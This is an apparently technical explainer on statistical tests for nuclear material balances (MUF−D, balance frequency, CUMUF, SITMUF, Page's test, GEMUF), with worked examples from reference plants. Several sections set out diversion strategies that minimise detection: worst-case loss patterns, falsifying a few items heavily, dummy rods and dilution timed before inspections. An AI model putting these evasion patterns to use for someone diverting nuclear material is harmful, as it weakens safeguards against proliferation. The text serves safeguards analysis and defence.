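Suppose that M kilograms are missing and that the operator has overstated the closing inventory by F kilograms. Leaving measurement error aside,

MUF = M − F

D = −F

MUF − D = M

The table shows this for the reference plant, where somebody has taken 8 kg and 42 kg really remain.

| | Nothing falsified | 5 kg falsified | All 8 kg falsified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported closing inventory | 42 kg | 47 kg | 50 kg |
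| MUF | +8 kg | +3 kg | 0 kg |
| D | 0 kg | −5 kg | −8 kg |
| MUF−D | +8 kg | +8 kg | +8 kg |

Overstating the shipments, or understating the receipts or the opening inventory, gives the same result, because the signs in D match those in MUF.

Honest errors by the operator, such as those from a scale that reads high, also cancel in MUF−D because they enter both MUF and D. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980), in *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances*, consider this an important argument for the statistic, because inspectors do not have to rely on the operator's estimate of its systematic error.

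### The uncertainty of MUF−D

In general, the variance of the difference is

Var(MUF − D) = Var(MUF) + Var(D) − 2 Cov(MUF, D)

MUF and D share the operator's errors. If inspectors sample every stratum at random, and their own errors are independent of the operator's, the covariance equals Var(MUF). This is true even when they measure only a few items. D gives the random error of each sampled item N/n times the weight it has in MUF, but includes only n of the N items. The formula then becomes

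Var(MUF − D) = Var(D) − Var(MUF)

Suppose σD at the reference plant is 6 kg. The variance of MUF is 13.67 kg², so the standard deviation of MUF−D is √(36 − 13.67) = 4.7 kg. With a 5% false alarm probability, the threshold is 7.8 kg and the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg is about 52%. If inspectors knew the operator's figures were not falsified, the MUF test would detect the same loss 70% of the time. The 3.29σ rule gives 15.5 kg as the smallest loss that MUF−D detects 95% of the time.

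To detect 8 kg with 95% probability, the inspectors would need to improve their own measurements enough to reduce σD from 6 to 4.4 kg. Better measurement by the operator would not raise the chance of detection. Halving the systematic error in the receipts, for example, reduces Var(MUF) and Var(D) by the same amount, so the chance stays at 52%.

More samples help only up to a point. When errors do not depend on the size of the item, Burr and colleagues give the variance for one stratum as

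σD² = N²(σR²/n + σS²)

where σR and σS combine the two parties' random and systematic errors. A larger n reduces only the first term. Inspectors can reduce part of the second by using more laboratories. In the IAEA's example of a low enriched uranium plant, distributing the samples among up to four laboratories instead of sending them all to one reduces the part of the variance that comes from differences between laboratories from 32,584 to 15,215 kg².

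The subtraction formula fails if the inspectors' errors are not independent. The IAEA's manual assumes that both parties sample material in the same way, so any systematic sampling error cancels in D. That error remains in MUF, and therefore in MUF−D. If this error is 0.2% of the reference plant's receipts, or 2 kg, the correct variance is 8 kg² larger than the formula gives. The standard deviation is then 5.5 kg, and the chance of detecting 8 kg falls to 42%.

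If inspectors skip a stratum, the operator's errors there also stay in MUF−D. More seriously, any falsification there stays too, because D contains nothing to offset it.

### One combined test or two separate ones

Inspectors could instead test MUF and D separately and investigate if either result is significant. To keep the overall false alarm probability at 5%, they might allow 2.5% for each test. The two tests rarely give false alarms together, because an error that raises MUF also tends to raise D, whereas a hidden loss lowers D. Their false alarm probabilities therefore nearly add. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found in *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (1975) that treating the tests as independent is a good approximation here.

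The table compares the options for a loss of 8 kg at the reference plant, with an overall false alarm probability of 5% in every column.

| How the diverter hides the 8 kg | MUF alone | D alone | MUF−D | Separate tests on MUF and D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All open | 70% | 5% | 52% | 60% |
| 2 kg open, 6 kg falsified | 13% | 26% | 52% | 25% |
| All falsified | 5% | 38% | 52% | 29% |

MUF−D detects a loss better than D alone, even when the whole loss is hidden in the records. In that case, MUF contains only the operator's measurement errors, and subtracting D removes them.

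If the loss is open, the separate tests do better than MUF−D, because the inspectors' errors do not affect the MUF test. This advantage depends on whether the inspectors' or the operator's measurements are worse. When Var(D) is more than twice Var(MUF), MUF−D has a larger standard deviation than MUF, and Avenhaus and colleagues show that the separate tests can then do better for some splits. When Var(D) is less than twice Var(MUF), MUF−D was better in every example they found. At the reference plant, Var(D) is 2.6 times Var(MUF).

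### A game between diverter and inspector

The inspector does not know how much of a loss a diverter would hide by falsifying figures and how much the diverter would take openly. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a zero-sum game over the probability of detection, which the inspector tries to raise and the diverter tries to lower. The inspector chooses the test and thresholds that guarantee the highest probability of detection, whatever split the diverter chooses.

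If the inspector tests D and MUF separately, with equal thresholds in standard deviations, the diverter at the reference plant does best by falsifying about 6 of the 8 kg, which leaves a 25% chance of detection. The inspector can respond by allowing more false alarms for D and fewer for MUF. Avenhaus and colleagues found that the best thresholds do not depend on the size of the loss. At the reference plant, these thresholds give false-alarm rates of about 3.2% for D and 1.8% for MUF, but they raise the guaranteed probability of detection by less than one percentage point.

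The inspector can also choose a different kind of test. For any known split, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the test with the highest detection probability. Avenhaus and colleagues found that this probability is lowest when the diverter falsifies everything, and that the best test is then MUF−D. Since MUF−D has the same detection probability for every split, the diverter cannot gain by changing strategy, and the inspector is guaranteed a 52% chance of detection at the reference plant.

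Inspectors still cannot ignore MUF, even though the diverter's best strategy leaves it unchanged. If they tested only D, the diverter would take everything without falsifying any figures, and the chance of an alarm would be no higher than the false alarm probability.

There are also practical reasons to keep the tests separate. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic argue that a safeguards authority wants to see which test triggered the alarm, because this suggests where the error or loss occurred. Operators also test MUF for their own purposes. If the inspectors' MUF−D were significant and the operator's MUF were not, the two sides would need a procedure for resolving contradictory results for the same period.

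### Large falsifications in a few items

The 52% guarantee assumes that the operator falsifies every item in a stratum by the same amount. Suppose the reference plant overstates its 200 outgoing batches by 8 kg in total. If the operator adds 40 g to each batch, any sample will show an average discrepancy of about 40 g. If the operator instead adds 4 kg to each of two batches, a random sample of 20 will miss both of them 81% of the time, and D will not reflect the falsification. A sample that includes one of them will give a D of −40 kg.

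D still averages −8 kg but no longer follows a bell curve. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that falsification widens the spread of both D and MUF−D. Detection probabilities can therefore be far too high if they are calculated from a bell curve with the spread expected without falsification.

Inspectors deal with large falsifications by also testing the difference for each item separately. Such a test would easily catch a 4 kg discrepancy in a 5 kg batch, provided the inspectors measured that batch. If r items out of N are false, the sample size needed to include at least one of them with probability 1 − β is approximately

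n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the two false batches, inspectors would have to measure 155 of the 200. If the operator spread the 8 kg over 20 batches, 28 measurements would be enough, but each discrepancy would be only 400 g and harder to distinguish from measurement error.

### A highly enriched uranium plant

Avenhaus and colleagues applied the theory to NUKEM's plant near Hanau in West Germany, which made fuel from highly enriched uranium for research and high-temperature reactors. They used slightly adjusted data from October 1977 to April 1978. The plant began this period with 1,334.5 kg of uranium-235, received 231.2 kg and shipped 118.2 kg, and MUF was exactly zero.

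The calculated σMUF was 2.87 kg, so a test on MUF would detect an open loss of 9.4 kg, well below the significant quantity of 25 kg, with 95% probability. Waste and scrap made up about 0.6% of the inventories but contributed 59% of the variance, because their measurement had a systematic error of 20%. The calculation treats that error as independent at the two stocktakings. If both used the same calibration, nearly all of the error would cancel, and σMUF would be no more than about 1.9 kg.

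Their σD was 7.25 kg, which gives MUF−D a standard deviation of 6.7 kg. The detection probabilities below follow from these figures and a 5% false alarm probability.

| Open loss plus falsified amount | MUF−D | MUF alone, if nothing is falsified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 kg | 19% | 54% |
| 25 kg | 98% | over 99.9% |

In their comparison, separate tests on D and MUF did better than MUF−D if the diverter falsified little, and MUF−D did better over the rest of the range. They also argue that an operator must falsify the opening and closing inventories consistently, so 25 kg of false entries would let the operator divert only 12.5 kg of uranium-235. The 98% therefore applies to a smaller diversion than it first appears.

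The σD of 7.25 kg came from a plan to measure only one or two items in each class of material, including one of 6,050 items of intermediate products. Such a small sample works only if the operator falsifies every item in a class equally, which Avenhaus and colleagues call "highly artificial". They therefore also considered an operator who removes the whole contents of selected items. For a 95% chance of finding at least one such item in the opening inventory, they estimated these inspection times:

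| Uranium-235 removed | Inspection time |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 kg | 251 hours |
| 5 kg | 32 hours |
| 12.5 kg | 16 hours |

In their calculations for this case, cutting the inspection effort raised the probability of detecting a 5 kg loss. A loss smaller than the alarm threshold causes an alarm only if random error raises the result above the threshold, and a less thorough inspection increases that error. They concluded that their procedure gives sensible answers only when the loss is not too small compared with the measurement and sampling errors.

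The inputs were uncertain as well. NUKEM's staff supplied the measurement accuracies, some of which nobody had confirmed by experiment. The inspectors in the study only observed the operator's measurements of receipts and shipments, so D did not cover them. Leaving them out had little effect on the variance, because receipts and shipments contributed only 0.37 of the 8.33 kg² in MUF, but D could not have revealed false entries in those measurements.

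### Low enriched uranium plants

*Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981), written for a US programme that supported the IAEA, modelled plants that make reactor fuel from 200, 400 or 600 tonnes of low enriched uranium a year. The goal was to detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm probability per year. At 3% enrichment, 2,500 kg of uranium contains that much uranium-235.

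The main question was where inspectors should measure the product. The table gives the detection probabilities for plants that hold about a third of their annual throughput in inventory.

| What inspectors measure | Random and systematic error, each | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished fuel assemblies | 1% | 31.8% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| Fuel rods | 0.5% | 67.2% | 19.4% | 11.3% |
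| Pellets, before loading into rods | 0.1% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| Pellets, with better pellet and scrap measurement | 0.05% | 91.5% | 59.1% | 31.8% |

With inventories of about 80% of throughput, the probabilities were lower, down to 6.2% at the largest plant. No combination reached 95%.

The 200-tonne plant has a σMUF of 596 kg of uranium, so a MUF test would detect an open loss of 2,500 kg more than 99% of the time. If the operator may falsify the records and inspectors measure only finished assemblies, the chance of detection falls to 32%.

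When inspectors measure pellets at the same plant, the diverter in the model does best by taking 1,376 kg through large falsifications of individual items and the other 1,124 kg through open loss and small biases. The item checks miss the large falsifications 19% of the time and the MUF−D test misses the rest 49% of the time, so both fail in 9.5% of cases. At the larger plants, MUF−D is so insensitive that the diverter has no reason to risk large falsifications.

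Taking more samples raised the detection probability less at the largest plant. With better scrap measurement and the smaller inventory, cutting the number of accurate measurements from 144 to 49 lowered the probability from 28.5% to 25.1%. At a 200-tonne plant with a large inventory, cutting the number from 93 to 43 lowered the probability from 89.0% to 61.9%. The full plans took an average of 47 to 193 person-days a year on site, no more than 61% of what the safeguards rules allowed.

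An operator can still replace the uranium after inspectors have measured the pellets. Reardon and colleagues calculated that a diverter would need 862 dummy rods to obtain 2,500 kg. Inspectors would have to check 20 rods a month at the smallest plant and 60 at the largest to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy.

A diverter could also dilute the uranium before it becomes pellets. At the 200-tonne plant, replacing 75 kg of uranium-235 with natural uranium over a year would lower the enrichment only from 3.00% to 2.96%. Radiation measurements on finished rods would probably miss this. A chemical analysis of one diluted pellet would detect the dilution 64% of the time, but only if inspectors could open a rod. An operator with a week's notice of a visit could make sure the pellets waiting at the loading station had the declared enrichment.

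## Does striking a balance more often help to catch a slow diversion?

Striking a balance more often usually does not help. If an inspector has a fixed period to cover and a fixed false alarm probability, and does not know how a diverter will spread a loss over that period, the safest test is to add up the interim balances and use only the total. A single balance over the whole period would give the same total, so the interim balances do not raise the guaranteed chance of detection. Avenhaus and Jaech established this in 1981 in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*. People may expect more frequent balances to help because a shorter period has less throughput and therefore a smaller σMUF.

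### An example with two balances

Suppose a plant closes a balance in June and another in December. Staff measure the June stock with a standard deviation of 2 kg, or a variance of 4 kg². The other measurements in each balance add 1 kg², so each MUF has a variance of 5 kg².

The June stock closes one balance and opens the next, so an error in measuring it changes the two MUF values by equal and opposite amounts. The covariance between the two is therefore −4 kg². When the inspector adds them, the June error disappears:

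variance of the sum = 5 + 5 − 2 × 4 = 2 kg²

A diverter now takes 2 kg in each half of the year. The sum shifts by 4 kg and has a standard deviation of 1.41 kg. With a 5% false alarm probability, the chance of detection is Φ(4/1.41 − 1.645) = 88%.

If the inspector tests each balance separately, each test can have a false alarm probability of only about 2.5%, which puts the threshold at 1.96 standard deviations, or 4.4 kg. A loss of 2 kg exceeds that threshold only if measurement error adds more than about 2.4 kg, which happens about 14% of the time. The chance that at least one of the two tests gives an alarm is slightly under 29%.

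### Why no other test guarantees more

The general argument covers any number of balances. X is the column of MUF values, and M is the column of amounts taken in each period, which add up to m. Σ is the covariance matrix, with the variance of each balance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. **1** is a column of ones, so **1**ᵀX is the unweighted sum of the balances and **1**ᵀΣ**1** is the variance of that sum.

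Suppose that the inspector knows M in advance. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the best test, which is a weighted sum of the balances with weights Σ⁻¹M. Its detection probability is

Φ(√(MᵀΣ⁻¹M) − k)

where k is again 1.645.

A diverter who wants m kilograms in total will choose the pattern that makes MᵀΣ⁻¹M as small as possible. At the minimum, moving a gram from one period to another must make no difference, so every entry of Σ⁻¹M has to be the same. M is therefore proportional to Σ**1**, and scaling it to the right total gives

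M* = mΣ**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ**1**)

Each entry of Σ**1** is a row sum of the covariance matrix, which equals the covariance of a single balance with the total. The diverter therefore takes most in the periods whose errors contribute most to the error of the total. Sandia National Laboratories' *CuMUF*, another part of the MAPIT manual, calls this pattern the worst case for any statistical test.

Against M*, the best weights are Σ⁻¹M* = m**1**/(**1**ᵀΣ**1**). They are all equal, so the best test is the plain sum, with a detection probability of

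Φ(m/√(**1**ᵀΣ**1**) − k)

This probability depends on the total loss but not on how the diverter divides it, so a test on the sum has the same chance of detecting every pattern. No other test does better against M*, so none can guarantee a higher chance of detection, whether it weights the balances differently or examines them one by one.

In the example, both row sums are 5 − 4 = 1, so the equal split is the worst case. The table compares three tests for a loss of 4 kg, with a 5% false alarm probability for the whole year.

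| Test | 2 kg in each half | 4 kg before June | 4 kg after June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the two balances | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Weighted sum that is best for a loss before June | 85% | 91% | 77% |
| Separate test on each balance | 29% | 46% | 46% |

An inspector who correctly guesses that the loss came before June gains three percentage points by weighting the balances 5 to 4. If the loss came after June, the same weights leave the inspector eleven points worse off.

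### What frequent balances do buy

The sum is available only at the end of the period. A diverter who takes plutonium oxide in January could turn it into weapon components within weeks, but an annual balance would not show the loss until December. Reprocessing plants get their most accurate balances by flushing out the equipment. Cipiti points out in *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems* that a flushout can come months after a loss. Flushing also costs the operator money because the plant has to stop.

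Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by measuring the stock while the plant runs and closing a balance every few days or weeks. If staff at the reference plant can measure its 50 kg inventory as well during operation as during a shutdown, with a random error of 1%, the standard deviation of a monthly balance is 0.78 kg, compared with 3.7 kg for the year.

Testing every month gives more chances for a false alarm. If each of n independent tests has a false alarm probability α, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, a formula Avenhaus and colleagues gave in 1972. For twelve tests at 5% each, that is 46%. To keep the yearly probability at 5%, the inspector has to reduce the false alarm probability of each monthly test to about 0.4%, which raises the threshold to about 2.6 standard deviations. The table uses these adjusted thresholds and tests each balance on its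 own.

| Balances a year | Standard deviation of one balance | Smallest loss within one period detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting 8 kg taken within one period | Chance of detecting 8 kg spread evenly over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.7 kg | 12.2 kg | 70% | 70% |
| 12 | 0.78 kg | 3.3 kg | over 99.9% | about a third |
| 52 | 0.71 kg | 3.4 kg | over 99.9% | about a tenth |

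Monthly balances are much worse than an annual balance at detecting a loss spread over the year, but far better at detecting an abrupt one. An abrupt loss stands out more against one month of measurement error than against twelve, and the alarm comes within weeks.

Moving from monthly to weekly balances triggers an alarm even sooner, but it does not make a smaller abrupt loss detectable. More than four fifths of the variance of a monthly balance already comes from measuring the two inventories, and a shorter period does not reduce that part. The extra tests also raise the threshold.

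The worst-case diversion pattern at the reference plant is almost even. With monthly balances and a total of 8 kg, the diverter takes 0.79 kg in each of the first and last months and 0.64 kg in each of the others. The first and last amounts are slightly larger because the errors in the year's opening and closing inventories do not cancel from the total. A diverter with no knowledge of statistics could come very close to this pattern by taking the same amount every month.

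Inspectors can keep the test on the year's sum and add monthly tests for early warning, with little loss of detection power. Suppose they use four percentage points of the 5% false alarm probability for the test on the sum and divide the remaining point among the twelve monthly tests. The guaranteed chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg then falls only from 70% to 66%, and the monthly tests would still detect an abrupt loss of 3.7 kg 95% of the time.

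Frequent balances also help to show when a loss happened. In the two-balance example, if the inspector knows that somebody took 4 kg in a single half-year, choosing the half with the larger MUF would identify the right one 83% of the time. The sum of the two MUFs doesn't show which half it was. A narrower time window leaves the inspector fewer camera recordings and transfer records to review.

### A simulated plant with daily balances

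*Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) describes an early attempt to measure these gains. Specialists from Japan, the United States, West Germany and the international inspectorates simulated a plant that each year reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel containing ten tonnes of plutonium. About 555 kg of plutonium is in the process at any time, about 95% of it in some 25 buffer tanks. Staff could measure the contents of those tanks without stopping the plant, ideally within the 8 to 24 hours that a solution stays in a tank.

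The other 30 kg is in extraction columns, evaporators and similar equipment. The workshop did not measure it and assumed that it stayed constant or fluctuated by about 10%. A 10% fluctuation is 3 kg, more than the 2.1 kg random error assumed for the measured inventory in one of the detailed cases. Gupta acknowledges that larger fluctuations would make the method less sensitive.

The workshop tried eight basic kinds of test on series of 35 balances. The losses in these series began in period 1, 11 or 21 and lasted five or ten periods. With the more accurate throughput measurements, a single test on the sum after the last balance detected the smaller of two losses 52% of the time, whenever it occurred. Testing the running sum after every balance detected that loss almost every time if it began in period 1. If it began in period 21, this test detected it 57% of the time when it lasted five periods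 and 48% when it lasted ten. By then the running sum had accumulated twenty periods of measurement error.

One test, which checks for changes in the pattern of the balances, did better than all the others and detected every loss in this group practically every time. But a patient diverter would choose something close to a uniform loss through all the balance periods, and according to Gupta, a test of this kind cannot detect a uniform loss because nothing changes.

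The workshop concluded that near-real-time accountancy detects smaller losses than conventional accountancy, and detects them sooner. Its simulations support this for losses concentrated in ten periods or fewer out of 35. The simulations are consistent with Avenhaus and Jaech's result, which concerns the worst case. If a diverter had spread the smaller loss over all 35 periods in the worst-case pattern, no test with the same false alarm probability could have detected it more than 52% of the time.

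In some follow-up simulations, striking a balance more often made a slow diversion harder to detect. The simulations spread a loss of about 30 kg over 10 to 200 days, after 21 balances without any loss. When the diversion took 30 days or less, the chance of detection was above 95%. When it took 40 days or more, lengthening the interval between balances from one day to ten raised the chance of detection from about 25% to 78%.

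### Splitting the plant into smaller areas

The proof also applies to balances for different parts of a plant over the same period, so dividing a material balance area cannot raise the guaranteed chance of detection.

The calculation for the June and December balances also applies to balances for two areas of a plant. For example, a dissolving area may pass solution to a purification area, with staff measuring the transfer once, with a variance of 4 kg². The measurement error enters the first area's shipments and the second area's receipts, so the covariance between the two balances is again −4 kg². A test on the balance for the whole plant has an 88% chance of detecting a 4 kg loss split equally between the areas, compared with 29% for separate tests on the two areas.

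If each area measures the transfer independently, the two errors no longer cancel. The sum of the two MUF values then has a variance of 10 kg², and the chance of detection is only 35%. The inspector should leave out both transfer measurements and calculate one balance across the outer boundary, which brings the chance of detection back to 88%.

An area boundary still helps to show where a loss occurred. If one of the areas contains only countable items, the boundary also does not make a loss harder to detect, because testing an exact count separately does not raise the threshold for the powder.

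A study by K. Ikawa, mentioned in the workshop report, may seem to conflict with this. It suggested that building a reprocessing plant as two parallel lines, each with half the capacity, might significantly improve the detection of protracted diversion. But if the two lines had separate instruments, they would have separate systematic errors, which partly average out in the plant's total. The improvement would then come from having more instruments, and the test on the total would benefit as well.

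### Systematic errors

Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors. According to Sandia National Laboratories, Burr and a colleague at Los Alamos, M. S. Hamada, later showed that more frequent balances and smaller areas still do not increase the probability of detection when systematic errors are included. The derivation above supports this conclusion, because it holds for any covariance matrix, whatever kinds of error produced it.

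Systematic errors reduce the advantage of the sum. Suppose the scale at the receiving dock adds the same error, with a variance of 1 kg², to both half-year balances. Each balance then has a variance of 6 kg² and their covariance is −3 kg², so the variance of the sum triples from 2 to 6 kg². The chance of detecting the 4 kg loss falls from 88% to 50% for the sum and from 29% to 25% for the separate tests, so the sum is still the better test.

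### When the assumptions fail

The result assumes that the inspector knows Σ exactly. In practice analysts estimate it, and the effect of a mistake depends on which error they misjudge. If the variance of the June stock measurement is really 9 kg² instead of 4, the false alarm probability of the separate tests rises from 5% to 17%, but the sum is unaffected because that error cancels. If analysts overlook the shared error of the receiving scale, the false alarm probability rises to 17% for the sum and 7% for the separate tests. Shared errors are the hardest to estimate, and they dominate at a plant like the reference plant, so the sum is vulnerable there. Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, address this by revising the covariance matrix as data from the plant accumulate.

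The result also assumes a diverter who picks the worst possible pattern. An inspector who knew the pattern could do better with a weighted sum, but Sandia National Laboratories observe that in practice nobody knows it. An inspector is more likely to have partial knowledge. An employee who steals powder when a supervisor is away, or a government in a hurry, will probably not spread the loss evenly over a year. If the inspector considers abrupt losses much more likely than slow ones, frequent tests may be the better choice even though they guarantee less.

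Finally, the result assumes that the whole diversion falls within the period being tested. A diverter could take the 8 kg from July to the following June, so that 4 kg falls into each of two calendar years. At the reference plant, each annual test would then have a 29% chance of detecting the loss instead of 70%. The chance of at least one alarm would be about half, provided that staff recalibrate the instruments between the two years. Testing the sum over both years does not solve the problem, since it includes two years of measurement error and delays the answer further.

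Without a fixed period, there is no single total to test. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) distinguishes "period-driven" testing, in which the inspector makes a decision at set dates, from "data-driven" testing, in which the inspector decides after each new balance whether to give an alarm or continue. It compares an annual test on the sum with more frequent tests over periods of one and two years, and argues that the data-driven view is the right one for near-real-time accountancy. In that view, the inspector wants an alarm as soon as possible after a loss begins, with a tolerable false-alarm rate, and needs a test that can run indefinitely.

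## Which sequential tests are used against losses spread over many periods?

Analysts mostly test a series of balances in one of two ways. The first is to test CUMUF, the running total of the MUF values. The second is to convert the MUF values into SITMUF, a series of independent values with a standard deviation of one, and apply Page's test, which keeps a running sum that resets to zero whenever it would become negative. CUMUF is better at detecting a loss that continues at the same rate through the whole series, while Page's test on SITMUF is better at detecting one that starts or stops partway through. Both tests assume that the operator reports its figures honestly, so neither replaces the inspectors' own measurements.

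### Testing the running total

After k balances, the running total is

CUMUFₖ = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFₖ

Testing only the last total gives the best guaranteed chance of detection, but the inspector gets no answer until the end. A sequential test compares the total with a threshold after every balance:

alarm if CUMUFₖ > c × (standard deviation of CUMUFₖ)

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) uses the same c for every balance, set so that the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole series is 5%.

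The earlier example of two half-year balances shows how repeated testing can make a spread-out loss harder to detect. Each MUF has a variance of 5 kg², and the covariance between them is −4 kg². For a single test in December, c is 1.645. If the inspector also tests in June, c has to rise to 1.94, which raises the December threshold from 2.3 to 2.7 kg. The chance of detecting a loss of 4 kg, split evenly between the two halves, falls from 88% to about 82%. But if all 4 kg is taken before June, the June test has a 44% chance of raising an alarm.

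Repeated testing lowers the chance of detection less when successive totals share more of their error, because each extra test then adds fewer new chances of a false alarm. In a two-balance example from Avenhaus and colleagues, the totals have a correlation of 0.75, c is 1.85, and testing twice lowers the chance of detection from 95% to about 93%.

They also show that, for losses large enough to matter, the diverter's best strategy against this test is to take everything in the last period. An inspector can therefore calculate a minimum chance of detection that holds for every pattern of loss.

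Sandia National Laboratories notes that CUMUF is weaker against later losses because the total accumulates measurement error. At the reference plant with monthly balances, the standard deviation of the total grows from 0.78 kg in January to 3.7 kg in December. A 3 kg loss in January is therefore 3.9 standard deviations of that month's total, but the same loss in December is only 0.8.

### Subtracting what earlier balances predict

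Consecutive balances share a stocktaking, so an inspector who sees an apparent loss in the first should expect an apparent gain in the second. A second apparent loss is therefore more suspicious than an isolated loss of the same size.

SITMUF accounts for this by subtracting from each balance the value that the earlier balances predict, and dividing by the standard deviation of what remains:

SITMUFᵢ = (MUFᵢ − sᵀΣ⁻¹m) / √(σᵢ² − sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

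Here m is the column of earlier MUF values, Σ is their covariance matrix, s is the column of covariances between balance i and each earlier one, and σᵢ² is the variance of balance i. Sandia National Laboratories omits the square root from the denominator, both in its online manual and in Shoman's guide. This gives the conditional variance, but the formula needs the conditional standard deviation.

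Suppose both half-year balances come out at +2 kg. Taken alone, each is 2/√5 = 0.89 standard deviations, which nobody would investigate. For the second balance, the calculation is:

predicted value = (−4/5) × 2 = −1.6 kg

difference from prediction = 2 − (−1.6) = 3.6 kg

conditional standard deviation = √(5 − 16/5) = 1.34 kg

SITMUF₂ = 3.6/1.34 = 2.68

The second balance is therefore 2.68 standard deviations from what the first one predicts. Without the square root, the result would be 2.0.

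K. B. Stewart arrived at the same calculation in 1958 by asking what figure to use for the stock at the start of a new period. In the example, the book figure for June has a variance of 1 kg² and the measured stock a variance of 4 kg². The most precise estimate therefore gives the book figure a weight of 80% and the measurement 20%. The measured stock is 2 kg below the book figure, so the estimate is 1.6 kg above the measurement. Starting the second period from this estimate raises the second balance from 2 to 3.6 kg. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that Stewart's method gives independent values only if errors do not carry over between periods. Errors carry over when, for example, staff do not recalibrate an instrument, and the analyst then needs the full covariance matrix.

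A computer can transform the whole series in one step. It factors the covariance matrix of all the balances into Σ = CCᵀ, where C has only zeros above its diagonal. This is the Cholesky factor, and

SITMUF = C⁻¹ × MUF

In the example, the rows of C are (2.236, 0) and (−1.789, 1.342). The first value is 2/2.236 = 0.89, and the second is (2 + 1.789 × 0.89)/1.342 = 2.68, as before. Sandia National Laboratories credits this shortcut to Picard and says the transformation was quite difficult without it.

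The simplest way to use SITMUF is to test each value separately. With two balances and a 5% false alarm probability for the year, the threshold is 1.96, and the chance of detecting the evenly split loss of 4 kg is 80%, compared with 29% for the original MUF values. SITMUF thresholds are also easier to set, because they depend on the number of balances and not on the plant's covariance matrix. But the analyst needs that matrix to calculate SITMUF, whereas with CUMUF the matrix is needed only to set the threshold.

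### Page's test

Testing values one at a time still misses a loss that raises each of them slightly. Page's test adds up the evidence. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and quality engineers use it, under the name CUSUM, to notice when a production process has drifted. Despite the similar name, it differs from CUMUF. After each new value y, the analyst calculates a score P:

P = max(previous P + y − k, 0)

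The score starts at zero, and an alarm occurs when it exceeds a threshold h. The test subtracts the constant k, called the reference value, every time, so the score tends to fall when nothing is missing. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good balances does not push it low enough to hide a later loss.

Here is the test on eight invented SITMUF values, with k = 0.5 and an illustrative threshold of 3:

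| Balance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SITMUF value | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Score P | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The score passes 3 at the eighth balance, although no individual value reaches 1.645, the threshold for a single test with a 5% false alarm probability.

The plain sum of these eight values is 7.0, or 2.5 standard deviations, which would also look suspicious. If twenty balances whose values added up to zero had come first, the sum would still be 7.0, but its standard deviation would have grown from 2.8 to 5.3, so the sum would be only 1.3 standard deviations. Page's score would still reach at least 3.2, which is why Page's test suits a loss that starts at an unknown time.

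**Choosing k.** Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* gives the rule of thumb that k should be half the loss per balance that the inspector wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. If a loss shifts the average value from zero to μ, a value above μ/2 is more likely to have come from a loss than from measurement error alone. Setting k = μ/2 therefore makes the score rise exactly when a loss is the more likely explanation. A k of 0.5 suits a loss that shifts the average by one standard deviation. If the shift is smaller than k, the score falls on average, and an alarm depends on a chance run of positive measurement errors.

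A small k therefore suits slow losses and a large k suits abrupt ones, so an inspector can run two Page's tests on the same series, one with each. With k = 0.25, the eight values above would bring the score to 5.0. With k = 1.5, they would leave the score at zero, but a single value of 4.5 would raise it to 3.0. Each test needs its own threshold, and the two thresholds must be set so that the tests together stay within the overall false alarm probability.

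**Choosing h.** A test that runs indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, so quality engineers describe it by its average run length, the average number of balances before an alarm. For k = 0.5 and h = 3, a standard approximation gives about 120 balances when nothing is missing, and about six after the start of a loss that shifts every value by one standard deviation. A false alarm every 120 balances means one every ten years with monthly balances, but one every two years or slightly longer with weekly ones. Keeping the false alarm probability at 5% a year would require an h of roughly 3.5 with monthly balances and 5 with weekly ones.

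Safeguards authorities also have to declare at regular intervals whether they have found a loss, so an open-ended test suits them poorly. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore end the series after a fixed number of balances and control the false alarm probability for that whole period.

### GEMUF

GEMUF, from the German for "estimated MUF", starts from MᵀΣ⁻¹MUF, the best test when the inspector knows the losses M, and replaces M with the observed MUF values:

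GEMUF = MUFᵀ Σ⁻¹ MUF

GEMUF is 8.0 for the two balances of +2 kg. With no loss, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per balance, so the 5% threshold for two balances is 5.99 and 8.0 triggers an alarm. GEMUF also equals the sum of the squared SITMUF values, here 0.89² + 2.68² = 8.0. Because the values are squared, two apparent gains of 2 kg would give the same result as two apparent losses of 2 kg.

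The table adds GEMUF and the other tests to the earlier comparison for a loss of 4 kg. Each test has a 5% false alarm probability for the year.

| Test | 2 kg in each half | 4 kg before June | 4 kg after June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum, tested once in December | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| CUMUF, tested in June and December | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Each SITMUF value | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| GEMUF | 72% | 77% | 77% |
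| Each original MUF value | 29% | 46% | 46% |

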